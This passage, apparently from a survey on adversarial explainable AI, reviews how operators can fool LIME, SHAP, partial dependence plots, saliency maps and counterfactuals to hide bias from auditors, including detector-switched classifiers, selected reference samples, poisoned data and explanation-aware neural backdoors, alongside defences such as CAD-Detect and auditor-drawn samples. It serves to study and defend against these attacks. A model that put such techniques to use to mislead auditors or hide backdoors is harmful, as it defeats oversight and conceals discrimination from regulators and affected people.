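In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 afterwards, while the decoy's coefficient rose from 0.0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool completely. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* claims in its introduction that neither explainer identified the protected feature as important for any test case, but with two decoys SHAP still ranked race first for a third of the COMPAS defendants.

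Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two decoys to SHAP's sum rule, which tends to spread attributions over several features. With two decoys, the harmless rule refuses people who carry exactly one of the two marks. A simplified calculation can assume that half of the reference cases carry each mark and ignore the query that is the unaltered case itself. SHAP then splits the credit for the harmless rule evenly between the decoys, so each gets half as much as a single decoy would. A single decoy overtakes the protected feature once the detector recognises more than half of the queries, but with two decoys, each overtakes it only once the detector recognises more than two thirds.

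The attack's success depended largely on the detector's accuracy. Slack and colleagues measured this accuracy on COMPAS with the F1 score, which combines the share of queries the detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector was fairly accurate, but was very vulnerable once F1 passed 0.8. The attack began to work on SHAP at an F1 of about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely.

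LIME's queries are also much easier to recognise. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack, their detectors were 99% accurate for LIME on all three data sets, but only 71% to 85% for SHAP. (These figures average the accuracy on real cases and on queries.)

When the detector mistakes real records for queries, the classifier applies the harmless rule to them and discriminates less. On real records, the classifiers built to fool LIME always gave the same answer as the biased rule. Those built to fool SHAP agreed with it in 91% of cases on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime. The bias was perfectly concealed on the crime data, but the 25% disagreement suggests that the harmless rule decided about half of the real communities, since a random rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance.

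The attacker needs to know which explainer the auditor will use, but not its exact settings. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The attack worked equally well when LIME's weights fell more or less steeply with distance, and when SHAP's reference data was summarised by 5 or 15 typical cases instead of the 10 the attacker expected.

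The experiment shows that someone can build such a model with ordinary software and a sample of real data. It gives no evidence of how common such models are, because Slack and colleagues wrote both rules themselves and studied no deployed system. Their examples are also extreme. An auditor who counted decisions by race would notice that the COMPAS rule labelled all African-American defendants, and nobody else, high-risk. A random column at the top of every explanation would look odd too, so German Credit is the most realistic of the three tests.

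However, counting decisions would not expose every biased model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a model can give two groups equal outcomes and still judge them by different criteria. They argue that post-hoc explainers can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The experiment by Slack and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that an innocuous LIME or SHAP report does not rule out bias in a model whose operator wants to hide it.

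### Drawing queries from realistic data

The attack fails if the detector cannot distinguish the queries from real cases. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) therefore changes the reference data that SHAP uses. Its method, Neighbourhood SHAP, weights reference people by exp(−D²/σ²), as LIME weights its altered copies. With a small width σ, only people similar to the one being explained have much influence. If an applicant earns 30,000 euros, mixing their file with that of someone who earns 31,000 usually produces a believable applicant, whereas mixing it with that of someone who earns 300,000 may produce an absurd combination, such as a low income with an enormous mortgage.

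Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained detectors on queries made in this way, so the simulated attacker knew about the defence. The detectors performed worse as σ got smaller. The researchers also repeated the COMPAS attack on ten randomly chosen people. With Neighbourhood SHAP, the decoy had no effect and race received a larger share of the attribution than with ordinary SHAP. Ten people are too few to show how often the defence would fail.

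The defence also changes what the attributions measure. Ordinary SHAP compares a person with the whole population, while Neighbourhood SHAP compares them with similar people, and the two methods can give the same feature opposite signs. In a model of bicycle rentals, the temperature on one very warm day had a positive attribution compared with all days but a negative one compared with other hot days. An auditor must also choose σ carefully. As σ approaches zero, every attribution shrinks to zero, because the reference people become indistinguishable from the person being explained, including in race. With a large σ, the method becomes ordinary SHAP again and has the same weakness. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of σ values, and warn that simple distance measures can mislead when there are many features.

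Another option is to fill in missing features only with values that occur together with the known ones. This also makes the queries realistic, but a feature the model never uses can then receive an attribution because it correlates with one the model does use. An auditor might accuse a model of using race when it only uses income.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead trained data generators to imitate the original records and used the generated data in LIME and SHAP. The best generator, TreeEnsemble, builds a set of random decision trees from the original data and creates a new case by following a path down a tree, setting feature values along the way. To make the test harder, they also let the attacker train the detector with the same generators.

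On COMPAS and German Credit, LIME became considerably more robust with two of the three generators. The third made it less robust, probably because its settings were poor. None of them helped much on Communities and Crime, where many features are percentages that must add up to 100. The generators probably produced data that broke such rules, and the detector could learn to recognize the violations. SHAP was most robust with TreeEnsemble but remained easier to fool than the improved LIME. IME, an older explainer that estimates Shapley values purely by sampling, was quite robust without any change.

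An attacker who expects realistic queries can also apply the biased rule only when the detector is very sure that a case is real. In tests on COMPAS, this made the explainers rank race first less often, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja judged that they still did so often enough to alert a regulator. Applying the rule less often also means that the classifier discriminates against fewer real people.

An auditor's main obstacle is getting the data. A generator's quality depends on the records it learns from, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. The improved LIME also gave considerably different explanations from the original when there was no attack, so an auditor cannot treat every difference as a sign of fraud. Baniecki and Biecek list further variants, including a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that excludes combinations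 the user forbids. Carmichael and Scheirer object that an expert has to write these restrictions by hand.

### Detecting the switch between rules

Carmichael and Scheirer look for the inconsistency that the switch creates. If a model labels real African-American defendants high-risk but labels very similar queries at random, many of its answers to the queries will conflict with its answers to nearby real cases. Their method needs a set of realistic cases, which the auditor collects and submits to the model. For each query, it finds the 15 nearest of these cases and calculates

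score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the farthest of the 15 that received the same answer as the query, and d_other the distance to the farthest that received a different answer. If all 15 neighbours received the same answer as the query, the score is 1, and if none did, it is 0.

The detection method, CAD-Detect, in effect measures how far the average of these scores drops from a separate group of realistic cases to the queries. A large drop suggests a hidden switch. Carmichael and Scheirer tested five attacked and three unattacked classifiers with each explainer, using the same three data sets as Slack and colleagues. With SHAP, the drop was between 0.12 and 0.25 for the attacked classifiers and never above zero for the others, so the two groups were easy to separate.

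With LIME, the method barely worked. LIME's queries are so unlike real cases that even a model without an attack gives erratic outputs for them. The highest result without an attack was 0.11 and the lowest with one was 0.12, and each varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs. Carmichael and Scheirer report that a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 separates all the cases, but they could find it only because they knew which classifiers were attacked. An auditor with a single unknown model could easily get a false alarm or miss an attack.

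A companion method, CAD-Defend, repairs the explanation by discarding queries with suspiciously low scores and drawing new ones until there are enough. It returned the protected feature to the top of most explanations. The exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where CAD-Defend made the protected feature appear more often in second place but not in first.

Both methods require the auditor to send many queries, which may cost money and attract attention. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest sending the queries slowly. They also consider an attacker who notices a burst of queries about nearly identical people and switches to the harmless rule for all those queries. They propose shuffling together queries about different people, which should make the pattern harder to spot, but they report no test of this.

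They did not test an attacker who uses the harmless rule only some of the time. In the example with 1,000 queries, if the attacker answered only 600 by the harmless rule, q would have a coefficient of 0.6 and p a coefficient of 0.4. The decoy, q, would still rank first, and fewer answers would conflict with those for real cases. But an auditor who read beyond the top reason would see the protected feature in second place. An attacker could also choose a harmless-looking rule that usually agrees with the biased one, for example by using a district where most residents belong to the protected group. The answers would conflict less often, but the feature shown in the explanation might itself arouse suspicion.

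All these defences assume that the model receives only the content of a query. If the operator recognises the auditor's account, it can apply the harmless rule to everything the auditor sends, including realistic cases. The answers would be consistent with each other, so CAD-Detect would find nothing. To expose this, the auditor would have to compare the answers with decisions real people had received.

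### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME holds up against mediocre detectors but fails abruptly as detectors improve, while SHAP weakens early but slowly. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine these strengths in *SHLIME* by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results. In their tests, the combined explainer's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

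This does not show that the combination would withstand an attacker who knew about it. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP alone, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Such an attacker could train one detector on both kinds of queries.

Multiplication also has weaknesses. In Slack and colleagues' COMPAS example, the attack reduced LIME's coefficient for race to 0.0, so the product would be zero however much weight SHAP gave to race. SHAP values can also be negative, as they were for the loan applicant's income and debt, although Chauhan and colleagues state that they lie between 0 and 1. If LIME and SHAP both give a feature a negative score, the product is positive, and a reason for refusal looks like a point in the applicant's favour. Chauhan and colleagues did not test whether the combined scores explain an honest model well. As with averaged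 saliency maps, keeping the explanations separate may be more useful, especially since a classifier built to fool LIME does not fool SHAP.

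## SHAP reports computed on selected reference data

A company can change a SHAP result without touching the model, by choosing the reference data. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of a feature, in the form given by Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, is

weight × (value − reference mean)

Suppose a yes/no feature has weight 2 and an applicant has it, so its value for her is 1. If 20% of the reference people have the feature, its attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If 70% have it, the attribution is 0.6, even though the applicant and her score are the same.

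However, SHAP's sum rule means that the baseline (the average output for the reference people) must be 1.0 higher in the second report. An auditor who knows the average output for all applicants can notice this. To prevent that, the company could also pick reference people with lower values for a second feature. If that feature has weight 1 and its reference mean falls by 1.0, the baseline returns to its old level and the feature's attribution rises by 1.0. This moves the missing attribution to a feature that may attract less attention.

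### A selected sample that looks random

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) uses this weakness to attack a fairness audit. In the paper's scenario, the auditor first obtains the model's output for everyone in the company's data, grouped by a sensitive feature such as gender, and finds that women receive lower scores. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, which can be true. For example, if an employer hires people to carry heavy objects, a model that considers only height and muscle mass will still favour men.

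The auditor uses SHAP to settle the question, with women as the cases and men as the reference data. The attributions, averaged over all pairs of a woman and a man, add up to the gap between the two groups' average scores. If gender accounts for much of the gap, the company may not deploy the model. For privacy reasons, the company hands over full records for only a few people from each group, 200 in the main experiments. Samples of this size are normal, and some explainers in the SHAP software draw only 100 records from a larger reference set.

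The company draws the women at random but not the men. For each man, it calculates how much weight gender would get if he were the only reference person, and it makes men with low figures more likely to be selected. A penalty keeps the distribution of the selected men's scores close to that of all men. The company also simulates the audit beforehand and keeps only selections that would rarely fail it.

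All the men have the same value for gender, so selecting among them cannot change that feature's mean the way it did in the linear example, but it can exploit interactions between features. Suppose a model deducts ten points from women without a degree and from nobody else. When a woman without a degree is compared with a man without one, SHAP attributes all ten points to gender. When she is compared with a man who has a degree, they differ in both gender and education, and SHAP attributes five points to each difference. If half of the men have degrees, a representative sample gives gender an average of −7.5 points, while a sample of only men with degrees gives −5. All the men have the same score, so no test based only on scores can distinguish the two samples.

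The auditor in the scenario has only scores for the full data set and runs two tests on each group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of scores in the company's sample and that in a random sample of the same size. The Wald test checks whether the sample's average score is too far from the group's. To keep the overall false alarm rate below 5%, each of the four tests uses a threshold of 1.25%. On honest samples, the false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%.

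With 200 records, these tests are lenient. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wald test accepts a shift of about 0.05 in the average score, almost half the gap between the groups in the COMPAS data. With 5,000 records, it would accept a shift of only about 0.01.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The table shows how much the sensitive feature's attribution typically fell.

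| Data set | Sensitive feature | Gap in average score | Median fall in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.11–0.12 | about 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | Age | 0.10–0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult Income (1994 US census) | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of population | 0.50–0.54 | about 50% |

Results varied within data sets, and the best attack on the last two also reached 90%. In one Adult Income example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. Repeatedly drawing random samples and keeping the most convenient one was less effective in the same computing time.

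The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection, but the company knew these tests and had checked its selection against them beforehand, so a different test might have caught it. The attack also changes only the explanation for the gap, which the auditor can still see. It targets one feature at a time. When Laberge and colleagues tried it on gender, relationship and marital status together in a preliminary trial, two of the three attributions fell considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

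### Changing how age and race are encoded

Even with honestly drawn records, the way each feature is represented can change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained a model on exact ages and then gave the explainer ages sorted into groups. In a data set on incomes in Virginia, they used twelve age groups of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its group. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

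For example, suppose a linear model adds one point per year of age and the reference mean is 45. For a 30-year-old applicant, age has an attribution of −15. If every age under 50 is treated as 38 and the reference mean stays at 45, the attribution is −7. But the attributions then add up to the score of a 38-year-old, which is eight points higher than the applicant's real score. An auditor who has the applicant's original record and score can find this mismatch.

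The measure that Hwang and colleagues call fidelity is less strict, requiring only that the attributions add up to the right decision, approval or refusal. They used a search program to find age boundaries that made age look as unimportant as possible while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width groups. With two age groups, fidelity on the income data was 88.6%, so about 11% of the explanations contradicted the decision they were meant to explain. With seven groups, it was 94.6%. Checking fidelity hardly helps for race. In data on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while fidelity was still 98%.

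Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model on grouped ages, which changed age's rank by up to 20 places. This is weaker evidence of deception, since a model that sees only broad age groups may actually rely less on age. Splitting a feature can affect its rank as much as merging its values. When software turns race into several yes/no columns, each column may rank low. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns before ranking race, and auditors should do the same.

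### Poisoned data behind partial dependence plots

Auditors also use plots that describe a model's overall behaviour. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. For each value z, the software sets the feature to z in all N records and averages the model's answers:

PD(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(record i with the feature set to z)

The plot for one column uses the values of the other columns as they are in the data, so changing those values can change the plot. For example, if a model multiplies age by (blood pressure − 120), the plot for age slopes upwards when the average blood pressure in the records is above 120 and downwards when it is below. In a model without interactions, changing the other columns can only move the whole curve up or down.

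Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, used this effect on a model that predicts heart attacks. They made the plot for age either rise or fall by altering two other columns and leaving age unchanged. They made the prediction appear to be about 0.5 for both sexes by altering three columns. They also produced a plot that made the model look suspiciously dependent on sex, which someone could use to discredit it.

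They call the changes to the data small, with an average distance of 0.02 to 0.03 between the old and new distributions, where zero means identical. If that average includes the unaltered columns, the altered ones moved several times that distance.

Complex models were easier to misrepresent. On the heart data, the average change in the plot was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a decision tree, all on the same scale. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor cannot see the original data. When Laberge and colleagues applied the same kind of data poisoning to SHAP's reference data, their tests soon detected it on Marketing and on Communities and Crime. This poisoning method invents new values without regard to how features depend on each other, while Laberge and colleagues' own attack selects real people.

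### Giving people each other's scores

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, describe an attack called identity re-association. The attacker controls the list of scores after the model has produced it, and could be a broker who resells access to the model or someone who runs the reporting software. The attack changes neither the model nor the reference data. The attacker can query the model and knows each person's protected feature, such as gender, but has no access to the model's architecture, training data or decision logic.

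The attacker sorts people by score, then randomly swaps the scores of many pairs who rank close together, one person from each group. The set of scores stays the same, but some scores now belong to different people. Yuan and Dasgupta had earlier proposed cruder swaps and argued that exact Shapley values cannot detect them, because swapping scores does not change the average score. Practical versions of SHAP can sometimes detect these swaps. In Yuan and Dasgupta's analysis of a linear model, the sum rule assigns the whole change in a person's score to the protected feature.

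Khan and Khan report that their smaller swaps reduce this attribution to practically zero, but they support the claim only with charts for a data set of 520 diabetes patients. Their fairness results are mixed. With one setting, the gap between the sexes in the share of positive predictions fell from 0.47 to 0.01, but the gap in how often the model correctly identified true cases grew from 0.09 to 0.13 and changed direction. For a neural network on the German Credit data, five of the six settings widened the gap in positive predictions, in one case from 0.06 to 0.14. The swaps always move the same group down the ranking, which widens the gap when that group already has lower scores.

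Given these results, an auditor could compare the reported scores with the scores people actually received, and calculate error rates as well as approval rates. The auditor could also submit the same record alone and in several different batches. An ordinary model gives the record the same score each time, whereas swapping makes the score depend on the other records in the batch.

### Checks on the reference data

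The best protection against a company choosing a favorable sample is for the auditor to draw the sample. The company first fixes a numbered list of all its records, and the auditor then picks numbers at random. If the auditor picked first, the company could remove inconvenient records from the list. If the list is confidential, the company can publish a commitment, a cryptographic value that binds the company to the list without revealing it.

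This does not help if the list was incomplete from the start or if the answers are false. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers an auditor who writes the queries and a platform that manipulates its replies. To detect the manipulation, the auditor needs independent knowledge of which answers are plausible, for instance from a labelled data set. If that knowledge is wrong, the auditor may accuse an honest platform.

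When the company chooses the sample, an authority with access to the full data can test it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that selects records to make two groups' approval rates look similar. One of the paper's proposed tests draws many random samples of the same size as the company's and measures how far each is from the full data. The authority treats the company's sample as suspect if its distance falls outside the range that covers 95% of the random samples.

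Lafargue and colleagues test a sample with several distance measures and treat it as manipulated if it fails any one test. This makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. Four independent tests at the 95% level would together reject about 19% of honest samples, which is why Laberge and colleagues used a stricter threshold for each of their tests.

Fixing the encoding and the sample in advance stops a company from changing them later until it likes the result, but the company has the model and can try different versions before it commits to one. The auditor should therefore choose the random numbers after the company commits, and ask for the original values along with the grouped ones. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data preparation decisions, but offer no technical defence against encoding attacks.

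Repeating the calculation on several samples shows how much the result varies by chance. In the linear example, if 20% of all applicants have the feature, about 95% of random samples of 100 people would give an attribution between 1.44 and 1.76. A reported value of 0.6 would be far outside this range. But the samples must come from the auditor, because if the company selects them all with the same bias, the results will be similar but wrong.

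Comparing the baseline with a known average is the easiest check and catches careless selection. The Wald test in Laberge and colleagues' scenario is essentially this comparison, and their attack passed it. The auditor can make the check harder to pass by also comparing the average of each feature. In the example with degrees, the share of men with a degree would reveal the selection, and the company could disclose that share for all its male applicants without releasing individual records. A company that selects more carefully could match every average and still favour certain combinations of features.

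### When the choice of reference group is legitimate

Honest analysts can also disagree about which reference data to use, because different reference groups are suited to different questions. Comparing a refused applicant with all applicants shows what makes her unusual, while comparing her with people who were only just approved shows what separated her from approval.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, use harmless network traffic as SHAP's reference data, so that an explanation shows how an alarm differs from normal activity. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they replace the usual all-zero reference with a training record close to the classifier's decision threshold. Neither choice was meant to deceive. On a test of how well attributions matched a neural network's behaviour, integrated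 gradients scored better than DeepLIFT with the standard settings (0.57 against 0.51) and worse with the new ones (0.43 against 0.54).

A company manipulates the result if it misstates how it chose the records, for example by calling a weighted selection random. If it names the group, gives a reason for the choice and draws people from that group at random, an auditor may prefer another group but has no grounds to allege fraud. A company that tries ten defensible groups and reports only the most convenient one is harder to judge, because everything in its report is true and no test of the sample will find a fault. The auditor can require the company to choose the group before it sees any results, or ask for results from several groups. If the feature in the linear example has an attribution of 1.6 compared with all applicants and 0.6 compared with applicants in the same occupation, both figures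 are correct, and the company should report both and name the group used for each.

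## Neural networks with a hidden trigger that changes the explanation

An attacker who can alter a neural network's parameters can build a false explanation into the network itself. Nobody then has to edit each image or select the reference data, because the stated explainer returns misleading maps even when someone runs it correctly on the stated model. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further. Their training minimised

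L = L_C + λ · L_F

L_C is the ordinary classification error, which keeps the network accurate. L_F measures how far the network's saliency maps are from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In one version, the attacker wants every map to highlight the outer frame of the picture, and L_F is the average squared difference between the network's map and this target. Two other versions share the aims of Ghorbani and colleagues' image edits. One tries to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, and the other tries to shift the map's centre of mass.

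Heo and colleagues manipulated three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They targeted GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. The networks started with accuracies between 72% and 76% and lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. On 10,000 test images, the share of misleading maps ranged from 27% to 99.9% and was above half in 17 of 18 combinations of network, explainer and version. The manipulation therefore affects the whole network but does not mislead on every input. The shares depend on thresholds for success that the researchers set.

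Another version swapped the explanations of two classes. In pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "African elephant" highlighted the truck, and the map for "fire truck" highlighted the elephant. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of the test pictures for VGG19, but on none for DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps correct. They disturbed pixels step by step and measured how fast the prediction score fell. When they started with the pixels that the original map ranked highest, the scores of the original and the manipulated DenseNet121 fell almost equally fast. When they followed the manipulated map, the scores fell more slowly than with pixels in random order. The network therefore still relied on the same parts of the image, but its new map highlighted others.

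The same method can hide discrimination. Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict incomes, and LRP showed that it relied heavily on race and sex. Fine-tuning almost removed both features from the explanation but barely changed the accuracy. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot detect this without the original model or the training data. But a regulator might be able to detect it by running their pixel test on the manipulated network alone and finding that the explanation does worse than chance. An attacker who expected the test might be able to train the network to pass it.

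Some developers add a similar term to the training objective with good intentions, because they want the network to rely on the object instead of the background. The term rewards explanation maps that match a person's idea of the right explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that such training may accidentally forge the explanations while the network still relies on the background.

### Directions that real data never occupy

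A network can keep its predictions and change its gradients because real data restrict its behaviour in only some directions. Suppose that a bank's records contain a mark for nationality, x₁, and a mark for preferred language, x₂, and that the two are equal for every applicant. A model that computes f = x₁ discriminates by nationality. An attacker can replace it with

f′ = x₁ + k · (x₂ − x₁)

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so all predictions stay the same. However, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1 − k, k). With k = 1, the gradient is (0, 1), and nationality no longer appears in the explanation.

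Photographs give an attacker many more such directions, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise and never occur in a real photo. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues studied this effect in *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent* (2020). The "manifold" is the thin surface, within the space of all possible inputs, on which real data lie. Noppel (2026) reports in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that Anders and colleagues proved that a model with an alternative, "fairwashed" explanation always exists.

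Their correction projects the explanation onto the directions in which real data vary. In the example with two marks, the data vary only along the line x₁ = x₂. The projection of (1 − k, k) onto that line is (½, ½) for every k, so the attacker's choice of k no longer affects the explanation and nationality reappears. But the unmanipulated gradient (1, 0) also becomes (½, ½), so the projection cannot show which of the two marks the model uses, which would matter for any applicant whose marks differ.

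An auditor also has to estimate the directions from data, and the estimate will be poor if there is little data or the company selected it. Noppel expects the projection to work, in principle, against manipulated models too, because it depends only on the data set. This reasoning is weaker for inputs with an artificial trigger, because they lie outside the real data, where the original and manipulated models need not agree in any direction.

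### One trigger, three possible effects

The manipulated networks of Heo and colleagues give strange maps for ordinary images, which may make users suspicious. A backdoor avoids this by keeping the maps normal until the trigger appears. Viering and colleagues proposed an early variant that reversed this. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the network gave manipulated GradCAM maps by default and returned to the original explanation when the image contained a particular pattern.

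In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) gave the first extensive demonstration that a trigger can control the prediction and the explanation together. They fine-tuned a network on a mixture of ordinary images and images with a trigger. Their objective again combined the classification error with the distance between the actual and the desired explanation map. The desired map was the original network's map for ordinary images and the attacker's chosen map for images with the trigger. In attacks that also aimed to change the prediction, they labelled all the triggered images "automobile".

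Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker only has to paste the trigger into an image or, for a camera system, put a sticker on the object. Without a backdoor, the attacker has to edit each image individually to change its GradCAM map, which Noppel estimates takes about 90 seconds for ten images on an ordinary graphics card.

The experiments used ResNet20, a small network that classified 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. Noppel and colleagues attacked gradient saliency, GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, which builds a map like GradCAM's but weights it by relevance propagation. The last column of the table gives the mean squared difference between the map that appeared and the one the attacker wanted, where 0 means identical. A GradCAM map that the attack had not targeted differed from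 the attacker's map by about 1.5.

| Effect of the trigger | Explainer | Accuracy without trigger | Result with trigger | Distance from desired map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map shows a square, prediction stays | Gradient saliency | 91.7% | 81.6% correct | 0.120 |
| | GradCAM | 91.6% | 89.3% correct | 0.043 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% correct | 0.057 |
| Map shows a square, prediction changes | Gradient saliency | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.031 |
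| | GradCAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.029 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.029 |
| Map looks normal, prediction changes | Gradient saliency | 91.6% | 100% "automobile" | 0.612 |
| | GradCAM | 91.3% | 99.9% "automobile" | 0.113 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% "automobile" | 0.121 |

A test on ordinary images would hardly reveal any of these backdoors, since accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. With gradient saliency, the trigger in the prediction-preserving attack still caused about one in ten predictions to go wrong. Gradient saliency was generally the hardest explainer to control, because its maps consist of scattered dots and the network could not easily learn to produce large, connected regions. Noppel and colleagues nevertheless judged that its maps in the third attack looked very similar to the originals.

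An analyst would notice a square in the middle of a saliency map. Noppel and colleagues therefore also trained networks to show a fixed blurry pattern, which looks like a failure of the explainer and may lead the analyst to set the image aside. With GradCAM, the map matched the pattern almost exactly. Another version reversed the original map, so the least important regions appeared most important. The reversal is easy to notice in a picture, but harder to notice in a list when the analyst reads only the top ten features. A single network can also hold several backdoors. One network responded to four coloured shapes, each of which produced its own map.

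### Trigger detectors that rely on saliency maps

A saliency map often exposes an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger as the reason for the prediction. Two defences use this. SentiNet cuts out the region that GradCAM highlights and pastes it onto other images. If their predicted class then changes, the region is probably a trigger. Februus removes the highlighted region from every image and fills the gap with the output of an image generator.

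Both failed against the disguised backdoor, which keeps the map normal. SentiNet's cut-out overlapped the trigger by about 70% with an ordinary backdoor, but by less than 1% with the disguised one. In an example from Noppel and colleagues, GradCAM highlights a dog's head while the network classifies the image as "automobile", so SentiNet tests the head instead of the trigger. A classifier that used SentiNet's measurements was right in at least 99% of cases for the ordinary backdoor, but in at most 65% for the disguised one, compared with 50% for guessing.

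Februus reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%. The disguised backdoor still succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91% to 84% because the defence altered them too. Both tools use GradCAM, the explainer the attacker had trained against. A version that used several explainers might do better, but Noppel and colleagues did not test one.

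The attack also works on data other than images. Noppel describes a test on a detector of malicious Android apps, trained and evaluated on 129,728 apps. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The network classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. On average, the features highlighted in the explanations had a 99.9% overlap with the ten features most common in harmless apps.

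For apps without the trigger, the overall detection score (F1) barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67. However, the manipulated detector found 81% of the malicious apps instead of 70%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 57%. That implies about two thirds more false alarms, which an operator with good records might notice. The share of correct alarms varied by about 9 points between repeated runs, so the drop would not always be this clear.

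### LIME, SHAP and recommended changes

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients, but a manipulated model can mislead them too. In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) exploit the difference between the class a model predicts and the probability it gives. In the earlier loan example, the probability of refusal was 0.9 with both a missed payment and a change of address, 0.8 with only the missed payment, 0.4 with only the change of address and 0.3 with neither. If the bank refuses everyone whose probability is above 0.5, the missed payment alone determines the decision. LIME's coefficients reflect this, with 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the change of address.

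An attacker can change the four probabilities to 0.90, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.10. Every decision stays the same, but the coefficients become 0.41 and 0.39, so the change of address looks almost as important as the missed payment. Unlike the biased classifier of Slack and colleagues, this model does not need to detect the explainer's queries. Hegde and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which the attribution moves from the trigger to the opposite corner of the image.

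A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what change would have led to approval, such as 5,000 euros less debt. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that look fair to an auditor because the recommended changes are equally large for two groups of applicants. But if members of one group make a specific slight change to their applications, the software recommends a much easier route to approval.

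The trick works because many programs search for a counterfactual step by step, starting from the application, and stop at an approval that may not be the nearest. Two almost identical applications can therefore get very different recommendations. For example, the program might recommend earning 15,000 euros more if an applicant's income is 30,000 euros, but repaying 500 euros of debt if it is 30,010. An auditor can start the search from several slightly different versions of each application and compare the recommendations. This may still miss the effect if only one particular combination of small changes triggers it.

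### Knowing where the model came from

According to Noppel, an attacker can put a manipulated network into use by publishing or selling it online, replacing a running model during a break-in, or hiding a backdoor in a model that a service provider trains for a customer. An organisation can prevent some of these attacks by training the model itself or buying only from a supplier it can hold responsible. A signed model file helps to expose a later replacement, but it does not show that the signer trained the model honestly.

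Checking a model's origin protects an organisation from outsiders, but it does little for an auditor who suspects the organisation itself. In the income example of Heo and colleagues, the developer manipulates the model to deceive the regulator, so confirming who made the model does not help the regulator.

Even an honest developer can produce a manipulated model by training it on poisoned data. Hegde and colleagues carried out their attack only by adding altered copies of the kind that LIME generates, with suitable labels, to the training data. The developer therefore also needs to know where the data came from. Noppel knows of no work on checking training data specifically for attacks on explanations. Some existing checks use explanations to find suspicious examples, which an attacker might exploit.

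### Comparing, retraining and pruning

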